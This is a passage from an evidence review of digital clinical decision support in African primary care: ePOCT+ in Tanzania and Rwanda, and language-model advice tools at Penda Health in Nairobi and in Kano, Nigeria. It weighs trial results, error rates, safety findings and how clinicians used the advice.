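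The application required staff to enter an answer for nearly all of these items before they could continue. Yet observers saw staff ask about convulsions, a sign of dangerous illness, in only a third of consultations, and count the breaths of fewer than a third of the children who needed it. Staff used the application from start to finish in 95% of these consultations, so they must often have entered an answer without asking the question or doing the examination, although the application did allow them to estimate the breathing rate. If a worker enters "no convulsions" without asking, neither the application nor a supervisor reading the record later can detect it, and the application applies its rules as if the answer were true.

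Many of the omissions may have been harmless. Tan and colleagues give the example of a smiling two-year-old with a runny nose, who is very unlikely to have a danger sign. But to skip the questions safely for that child, a health worker has to rely on her own judgement, which the rules are supposed to supplement.

The observers also saw antibiotics prescribed in 37% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76% without. Staff recorded 31% and 68% at the same facilities on the same days. Staff therefore seem to have under-reported antibiotics by similar amounts in both groups, and the large difference between the groups is real.

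### What the software contributed

Each of these trials compared a package of software and other measures with usual care or slightly improved usual care, so any effect can be attributed only to the package as a whole.

| Trial | What the intervention group had besides the advice | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure and diabetes, Lesotho | Medicine supplied at home, visits to adjust it, two days' extra training | Home screening, lifestyle advice, referral to a clinic |
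| VITAL, Lesotho | Text messages, telemedicine, several months' medicine at a time | Digital records |
| ePOCT+, Tanzania and Rwanda | C-reactive protein and haemoglobin tests, oximeters, mentoring, comparisons with other clinics' prescribing | Tablets for record-keeping, refresher training |

This may not matter to a ministry that can afford the whole package, but it matters a great deal to one that plans to install the application without the mentors, or that wants to replace the rules with a language model and expects similar results.

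In Lesotho, the pills and the visits could account for most of the benefit. Gerber and colleagues note that earlier programmes in which community health workers gave advice but no drug treatment had little or no effect on blood pressure. The treatment rules have one target and two strengths of pill, and would probably fit on a printed card. Lay workers with that card, the same pills and the same visits might have done about as well, but the trial had no such group. Unlike a card, the software could also schedule visits, average the readings and let supervisors monitor the work remotely. Those functions may matter more to a ministry deciding whether to let lay workers prescribe than to any one patient.

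For antibiotics, there is more evidence about the individual parts of the support. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (Hardman, Chareka and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies from low- and middle-income countries. C-reactive protein tests reduced prescribing modestly in Vietnam and Uganda, but not clearly among children with fever in Thailand and Myanmar. In one of the Ugandan trials, community health workers followed rules that included the test, and the share of children who got antibiotics fell from 92% to 71%. The test alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 70% to 23%. The oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, probably explains even less, because the observers in Tanzania saw staff use it on only 15% of children with a cough or difficulty breathing.

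*Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports a randomised trial in Cambodia of an application much like ePOCT+, used with a C-reactive protein test and an oximeter. The combination made no difference to antibiotic prescribing, because health workers often did not follow the advice. The Rwandan nurses did not always follow it either, and the tool had not recommended about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed.

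Mentoring may have made the difference in Tanzania and Rwanda. In Tanzania, mentors visited every two or three months, kept in touch by phone and group message, and showed each clinic how its antibiotic prescribing compared with that of others. Tan and colleagues point out that this support focused on antibiotics and on using the tool, and hardly at all on examining children. Antibiotic prescribing fell by half or more, while examinations improved only modestly, although the software covered both. This would be expected if staff mainly changed what their mentors were monitoring. The evidence is indirect, because the rules may also have been easier to follow for prescribing than for examination.

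A trial could separate these effects by giving all clinics the tests and mentoring, and giving some the software and others a paper guideline. Kulinkina and colleagues plan to study how much the rules, the test and the mentoring each contributed, but they would have to use data from clinics that received all three.

### When the trial team leaves

Prescribing stayed low for ten months in the Rwandan centres that had ePOCT+ from the start, but mentoring continued throughout. After the trial, the researchers obtained ethical approval to continue ePOCT+ as a routine service, with a shorter consent process and no follow-up calls. They report no results from that period, and without the calls it will be harder to learn whether the children recover.

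The closest evidence on what happens later comes from other digital systems in the region, and it is discouraging. *Impact of electronic immunization registries and electronic logistics management information systems* reports that several Tanzanian regions stopped using their electronic systems for vaccination records and supplies after outside technical support ended. *Determinants of Facility-Level Use of Electronic Immunization Registries in Tanzania and Zambia* found that the odds of a facility using its registry fell by 1.9% a week in Tanzania and 12.4% a week in Zambia. At those rates, the odds would halve in about 36 weeks in Tanzania and five weeks in Zambia.

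These registries gave no advice on treatment, and staff may be more willing to keep using a tool that helps them with patients. But one likely reason for the decline was that staff still had to fill in the paper records, and ePOCT+ had the same problem. Some Tanzanian health workers had to enter a child's details in ePOCT+, the clinic's electronic record and a paper log. Both ePOCT+ teams want to build the tool into clinics' existing records.

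The Lesotho programme may be easier to sustain, because its workers already belonged to the government's system and collected the pills through the usual supply chain. But the trial paid them about $20 a month on top of a government stipend of about $40. Workers in both groups received the extra money, so it cannot explain the difference in blood pressure, but it may have kept them making visits. The University of Basel (2026), which led the trial, says the team will study cost-effectiveness next.

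## Language-model support for clinical officers in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used rule-based support before it tried a language model. Clinical officers do most of the work in its clinics, which are open day and night and record more than 1,000 visits a day. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to national guidelines rose within a year from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, though Penda was also trying to improve quality in other ways. But the trees covered few conditions, and officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on officers' notes on any patient.

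### A check at each step of the visit

In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically.

When a clinical officer types a patient's complaint and vital signs into the record and leaves that field, the system sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It also sends standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. The same thing happens after she fills in her clinical notes, the tests she wants, the diagnosis and the medicines.

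A green tick means the model has flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing. She still makes every decision and can close the window without changing her plan. If she does change it, the software checks it again. In one example from Korom and colleagues, a red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

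Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert, because officers who see too many start to ignore them. Missing vital signs still trigger one. Early versions also gave red alerts for many missing details of the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that threshold because acting on all of them would have changed how officers worked too much.

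### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

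The table covers March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its figures for the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
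| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

Even with the tool, the physicians found a treatment error in about half the visits. But when two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one. A preference for fuller notes is a more serious problem, because the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. If an officer asks about weight loss but doesn't write down the answer, someone who sees only the note will assume the officer never asked.

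OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. The random split and the blinded ratings limit how much its involvement could have influenced the result.

In the first weeks, officers with the tool seemed to make little use of it. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. (The software ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have seen.) Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% less common afterwards. As with the mentors in Tanzania and Rwanda,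 the tool might have achieved much less without people promoting it.

The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, but only in the group with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these officers had learned to avoid problems before any warning appeared. The officers may also have learned which details to type to avoid a red alert.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Penda telephoned them eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of these, 3.8% in the group with AI Consult and 4.3% in the group without it said they felt no better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to the quality of the care they had received. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they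 felt their illness had been taken seriously.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software, running hidden from the clinician, had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda found no report in which the advice had created a new risk, although such reports only cover harm that staff notice.

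### Advice that could have done harm

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined what officers did with particular pieces of bad advice, which a comparison of error rates does not show. It covered 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still had to press a button to get advice. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed what the officer had written before asking for advice, the advice and the final note.

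The doctors found a safety concern in 547 of the officers' original notes (37%), most often an unsuitable medicine. They judged that 99% of the model's responses fitted local guidelines, and found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. Some of these errors involved local shorthand or conditions. The model expanded "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

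In 115 visits (7.8%) the advice included something potentially harmful, which the doctors considered a major concern in 37. This advice reached the final note in 67 of the 115 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 other visits or parts of visits, the advice reduced a risk in the officer's own note. The paper's abstract describes that risk as fully removed in all 118, but its detailed results list it as fully removed in 67 and partly removed in 51.

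By this count, the tool made care safer more often than it made care more dangerous. But officers followed 58% of the harmful advice, while the tool reduced only 22% of the risks in their original notes. Some of this may be automation bias. In one case, an officer followed harmful advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

Inertia could explain much of the rest. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that the model had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to remove a risk. Officers made no change in response to the advice in 62% of the visits. In 362 visits, they kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

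Follow-up records showed no patient harmed by the advice. But the study had no comparison group, and the officers chose when to ask for help, so the visits may have been harder than average. All 1,469 visits also involved the longest form of feedback, which made up only 15% of uses, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Most officers preferred a one-paragraph summary.

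### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether the tool made patients healthier. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the automatic version and 51 to work without it, and enrolled patients from April to July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know this, then judged each possible treatment failure. A failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

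The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The researchers estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

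NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

### How the two results can point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw rates favour the control group while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. The most likely reason is that the trial randomised officers, which left the patients in each group unevenly spread across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At the Zimmerman clinic, 401 saw an officer without the tool and 1,088 saw one with it.

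The table uses these real patient numbers with invented failure rates. In this example, treatment fails three times as often at Zimmerman as at Pipeline, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both.

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Failure rate | Patients with the tool | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 585 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 3.0% | 1,088 | 2.25% |
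| Both together | 986 | 1.8% | 1,178 | 2.1% |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the group with the tool has a higher failure rate overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A few busy officers with unusually sick patients could distort the raw rates in the same way.

The adjusted ratio is the better guide, since it allows for such differences and the researchers had planned it as their main analysis. It is still imprecise, because there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, which is very little information for estimating how officers and clinics differ. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average,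 so the 14 results are not independent.

### Why rare failures need enormous trials

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When an outcome is rare, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a change from a failure rate of p₁ to p₂ needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a patient chosen independently. The researchers multiplied their numbers by 1.5 to allow for this.

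| True change in the outcome | Patients per group | Total, allowing for shared officers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,400 | 7,100 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 165,000 |

The first row shows the effect Agweyu and colleagues planned for, and their target of 9,000 patients left some room for dropouts. The second row is close to the effect they estimated. If the tool does cut failures by a quarter, a trial of this size had only about one chance in three of detecting it. They partly blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, and they had planned for 2%. The main problem is that they planned for the tool to halve failures, which was optimistic for software that advises officers already working under regular audits.

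The last row is close to the trial's rate of hospital admission or death, which was 0.4% without the tool (17 patients) and 0.3% with it (14 patients). The researchers estimated from simulations that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

Small numbers also limit what the trial can show about safety. The physicians attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the interval for its effect on these events ranges from a 70% reduction in their odds to a near doubling. The abstract's statement that AI assistance "was safe" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, a point also made in the paper's discussion.

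Better decisions may also have little effect on patient outcomes in primary care. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial's co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. An officer who stops prescribing antibiotics for colds gives better care, but those patients would have recovered within 14 days anyway.

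### A control group that knew the tool

Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk about their cases. In the earlier study, one clinician noticed that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". An error in the record system also gave some control officers access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits. Contact between officers and the access error would both make the groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

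Earlier use of the tool may matter more. Penda had offered the button version to its officers since February 2024, and half the clinicians in the previous study had the automatic version until 18 April 2025. The trial began four days later, with a similar number of officers from the same network, so many in the control group had probably used AI Consult for months. The trial would underestimate the tool's benefit if these officers had learned something lasting from it, and overestimate the benefit if they had come to depend on it and gave worse care without it.

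Penda audits its officers' work, gives them feedback and has laboratories and pharmacies on site, so its clinics had less room for improvement than most Kenyan health centres. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in places with fewer resources. It might also do less good there, because an officer can't act on a recommendation for a blood test if the clinic has no laboratory, and she won't get the recommendation if she keeps her notes on paper.

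The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it was a fair test of ordinary practice. But in the previous study, Penda's officers resolved few more red alerts than their colleagues until coaching began.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from officers with AI Consult higher. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high as for officers without it on diagnosis, 1.71 times on the treatment plan and 1.68 times on completeness. Unlike the difference in treatment failures, these differences were far too large to be due to chance.

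When the researchers looked at particular decisions, they found almost no improvement.

| Decision | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who got an antibiotic | 79% | 76% |
| Antimalarials given without a positive test | 24% | 20% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Newly diagnosed adults who started treatment for it | 24% | 17% |
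| Eligible young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |

Any of these differences could be due to chance. Some of the groups were small, with only 59 antimalarial prescriptions in total, so the trial could have missed real changes. But the comparison for high blood pressure included more than 5,500 adults and found no sign that officers with the tool diagnosed it more often. The antibiotic result contrasts sharply with the large fall in prescribing under the ePOCT+ package.

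The tool may have improved what officers wrote more than what they did, which would explain why their notes got better but their decisions did not change. The record system let them copy parts of the advice into their notes. A treatment plan might therefore include advice on diet that the patient never heard, and a physician reading it later would rate it highly. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, reviewers of notes also preferred the AI-assisted plans, while physicians on site saw little or no improvement. The Nairobi officers may also have improved in ways the listed decisions do not capture, since those cover only a few conditions.

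Officers with the tool spent less on antibiotics, an average of $3.71 per patient compared with $3.85 without it. The adjusted saving was 15 cents (interval 4 to 25 cents). It may have come from cheaper drugs or from small reductions in prescribing across all patients. Agweyu and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results and compared several types of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the finding needs confirmation. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff.

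The tool did not slow the clinics down much. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the earlier study it had lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, a difference that would have been a serious problem for a busy clinic. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

### A thousand red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, together with what the officer did next.

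| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat or clearly not 4.2% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in fewer than one case in five. They rejected it completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses they had followed at least some of it. Most of these were presumably partial changes, such as ordering a recommended test but keeping an unnecessary drug.

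Underuse was therefore a much larger problem here than overreliance. Experiments on written cases give the opposite impression partly because researchers plant so many errors in them. At Penda, the physicians judged only about one red alert in 24 unsafe or inappropriate. Training these officers to be more suspicious of the tool would probably make their decisions worse. In the earlier formula, they would gain more from raising a, the chance of switching to right advice, than from lowering b.

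The figure of 71.6% may be too harsh. The physicians judged from the record, while the officer knew whether the patient could afford the test or had refused the injection. An officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Alerts are also frequent. If 35% to 45% of visits begin with one, as in that study, an officer who sees five or six patients an hour gets about two alerts an hour, and may reasonably deal with the most urgent point and move on.

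Reviewers who look only at red alerts will also miss the problems that the software missed. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's last response about treatment was green. The figure for diagnosis was 21%. Some of these may be disagreements between physicians, but a green response does not prove that the officer's plan is right.

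### What the officers said

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. She listened and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong, and compares it to having a superior who tells her when she could do better.

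Obong'o and colleagues interviewed 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, about the button version. Seven described early scepticism or a fear that the tool would replace them. Training and help from colleagues won many over, and use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Twenty said the tool added useful ideas or feedback, and eight valued it for learning.

Their complaints were mostly practical. The model recommended drugs that are not sold in Kenya and tests that the clinics did not offer. It mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic, and its advice on treating dehydration and diabetes sometimes differed from the national protocol. Network failures made it hard to use, even in clinics with better connections than most.

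Some officers used the tool only for difficult cases, which saves time but relies on them to recognise which cases are difficult. Njeri's patient seemed to have a cold, so with the button version she might never have consulted the tool. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfidence leads officers to consult it too rarely, and Penda made the second version automatic partly for this reason.

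Thirteen people said the tool saved time they used to spend asking colleagues for a second opinion. One said they no longer had to "move from room to room". But unlike the model, a colleague can examine the patient. If officers stop consulting each other, the clinic also loses some informal supervision. Obong'o and colleagues did not measure whether this happened, or whether officers had become dependent on the tool.

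Officers gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the tool's responses they rated in 2024, but in the record review most visits ended without any change in response to its advice. In the survey at the end of the 2025 study, everyone with the tool who replied said it had improved their care, though more than a third did not reply. One wrote, "It improves quality but also can mislead."

### What a stronger model would change

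Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since these studies. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, since advice is of little use once the officer has moved on. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* found that several language models answered written cases more accurately and safely than Kenyan clinicians did. OpenAI's o3, a slower model that reasons before it answers, scored best on most measures, but the differences between the models were small.

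A stronger model should make fewer harmful recommendations and misread fewer abbreviations. It should also detect more of the errors that got those green ticks, and model quality probably matters most there. Better instructions, such as a list of the drugs and tests each clinic has, would be enough to fix some of the local mistakes.

A better model would help less with the red alerts. Replacing every neutral or unsafe recommendation with a good one would have changed 82 cases in 1,000, while officers did not fully follow the advice in 805. More reliable advice might persuade them to act on it more often, as officers told Obong'o and colleagues that unsuitable suggestions had made them trust the tool less. But most of the advice they did not fully follow was already good. Prescribing antibiotics for fever is also a long-standing habit, and GPT-4o could already recognise an unnecessary prescription.

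A stronger model also can't recover information the officer leaves out. Three of the 12 safety reports in the 2025 study involved missing information or a patient who left before the visit was finished, and no comment on the note could have changed the result.

The trial's main finding could change if a better model and more willing officers together had a much larger effect. A trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a halving of treatment failures. If the true reduction were closer to a quarter, researchers would need more than 30,000 patients to detect it.

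## Language-model support in Kano, checked against physicians and laboratory tests

In Nairobi, physicians preferred the notes of officers with AI support, although those officers prescribed much like colleagues without it. A physician who only reads notes can't tell which symptoms the officer overlooked or what illness the patient had. In Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine every patient after the health worker and offered laboratory tests for three common conditions. This tests the health workers' decisions much more closely than a review of notes. The study can't show whether patients recovered, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

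### Two plans for the same patient

The study ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics, one usually staffed by community health extension workers and the other by physicians. Twenty-one extension workers took part. The model was GPT-4, according to Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

In one example, a worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller, to a woman with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107. The worker wrote a full plan and sent it to the model through the electronic record. The model recommended measuring her blood pressure again and treating it if it stayed high, checking the joint for swelling or redness, and reconsidering naproxen, which can raise blood pressure. The worker could then revise the plan or leave it unchanged. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the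 advice as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with.

A physician then did a new assessment of the patient and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, research staff offered a malaria test to anyone with a recent fever, a urine test to women and girls with urinary symptoms, and a blood test for anaemia to adults with symptoms such as lasting tiredness. The physician saw these results only after the visit, then rated the worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

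The study included 660 patients. Because of a software error, physicians at first always saw the original plan before the revised one, and they tended to judge the plan they saw first more harshly. The analysis of their ratings therefore uses only the 491 patients who came after the researchers fixed the error, about 450 of whom had complete ratings.

This design slightly favours the tool, because any improvement from looking at the plan again counts as an effect of the advice. But it would not capture anything workers learned from the advice and applied to later patients, since that would also improve their original plans.

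### Many changes, few improvements

After seeing the advice, workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%, but the physicians saw little difference.

| Problem the physician found | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | 18.8% |
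| Missing medicine | 38.3% | 35.8% |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Unhelpful tests per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 |

Only the changes in missing medicines, missing instructions and unhelpful tests were statistically significant, and only barely. The study was large enough to detect a useful improvement in diagnosis if there had been one, since the 95% interval for missing diagnoses extends less than two percentage points in either direction.

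In about half the cases, the physicians judged the two plans equally harmful. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. The advice may have made the worst plans a little rarer, but that result is borderline.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) named four main outcomes in their analysis plan for *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*: any treatment error, severe errors, which plan was better, and correct treatment for the three tested conditions. None clearly improved.

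Hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the physicians' ratings. They correctly guessed which plan was AI-assisted only 58% of the time, and they rated a plan more favourably when they thought AI had been used.

### Tests for the wrong patients

The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The table shows how many patients the workers wanted to test before and after the advice, and how many the physicians wanted to test. Patients without relevant symptoms are counted as not having the condition unless a test showed otherwise. Patients with symptoms but no test result are left out.

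| Patients | Number | Worker, before advice | Worker, after advice | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Without malaria | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| With a urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Without a urinary infection | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| With anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Without anaemia | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The advice reduced unnecessary malaria testing. The researchers had instructed the model to recommend a malaria test only when nothing else explained the fever, and malaria was rare because it was the dry season. In the one malaria case that was lost, the model had recommended confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria medicine.

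For urinary infection and anaemia, the advice mostly added tests for patients who didn't have the condition. Workers requested 27 more anaemia tests, including some for patients with no result, and found one more case. That 4% yield compares with 11% among all the adults in the anaemia analysis, so choosing adults at random might have worked at least as well, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The 15 extra urine tests also found one more case, and at about 50 cents each, they could still be worthwhile.

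More testing would help only if it led to better treatment. Workers' plans included the wrong treatment, or wrongly omitted treatment, in 7.4% of the checks for these conditions before the advice and about 7.0% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The physicians requested a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so a plan that differed from theirs was not necessarily worse.

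### A weak filter

Abaluck and colleagues tested the common argument that bad advice from decision support does little harm because a person decides whether to accept it. They had a newer model, GPT-5, list GPT-4's recommendations and judge whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. GPT-4 made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

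Workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all recommendations, so workers were barely better than chance at choosing the useful ones. Readers can also use the paper's counts to calculate how often workers followed each kind of recommendation.

| Recommendation about | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
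|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Workers showed some judgement about which recommendations to follow on medicines and advice to patients, but almost none on tests. For tests and prescriptions combined, slightly more recommendations would have moved the worker's plan away from the physician's (0.92 per patient) than closer to it (0.86). Of the recommendations workers followed, slightly more moved the plan closer (0.43 per patient) than away (0.37). Their choices therefore prevented some harm, but they still followed more than a third of the unhelpful recommendations about medicines.

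The Kano workers filtered advice much less well than the dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, who were nearly twice as likely to switch to the AI's advice when it was right as when it was wrong. With the AI's help, those physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. In the formula for the gain from support, the Kano workers' a and b were almost equal, so having a person choose added little to the quality of the advice.

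The advice also looks worse in Kano than in Nairobi, where physicians in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues judged most red-alert advice safe and appropriate. This is partly because the standards differed. The Nairobi physicians judged whether the advice was reasonable given the record, while the Kano analysis compared it with what a physician decided after meeting the patient. Reasonable advice can fail to match that decision, for example by recommending an anaemia test that the physician didn't think of.

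Better filtering alone would not have fixed most plans, because the model often missed what was wrong with them. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary count of 3.7 differences per patient between the worker's and the physician's notes. The model made a pertinent suggestion about fewer than one in ten of them, and workers acted on about 3%. The count must have used a strict definition of "pertinent", since the later paper found about two recommendations per patient that would have narrowed the gap.

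### Better histories, slightly better advice

The advice may have been poor because the model had only the worker's note, which could have left out important symptoms. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues reran the model on each case, replacing the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's but keeping the worker's diagnosis and plan.

The advice on tests improved, with useful recommendations rising from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and unhelpful ones falling from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on prescriptions barely changed. Overall, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

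Better history-taking would therefore help, mainly with the choice of tests, but would close only a small part of the gap. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the physicians' notes were also incomplete or the model interpreted the same findings differently. Physicians may not write down everything they notice, such as how ill a patient looks. The model may also have relied too much on the worker's diagnosis, which it still saw in the second run.

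Nearly a third of the model's recommendations concerned questions or examinations that could have improved the histories. The patient was still there, so the worker could have acted on them, but judging by the revised notes, workers followed only 22% of these recommendations. A tool that suggests questions before the worker settles on a diagnosis might do better, but this study did not test one.

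Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, find that poor information had a larger effect in an experiment where ordinary people consulted language models about medical problems. The models named the right condition 95% of the time from doctors' complete descriptions and 64% of the time in conversations with users. The users got it right only 34% of the time. The way people described the problem lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and what they did with the answer lowered it by about 30 more. Health workers probably describe a case better than lay people do, which may be one reason better information made less difference in Kano.

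### Reading the notes and meeting the patient

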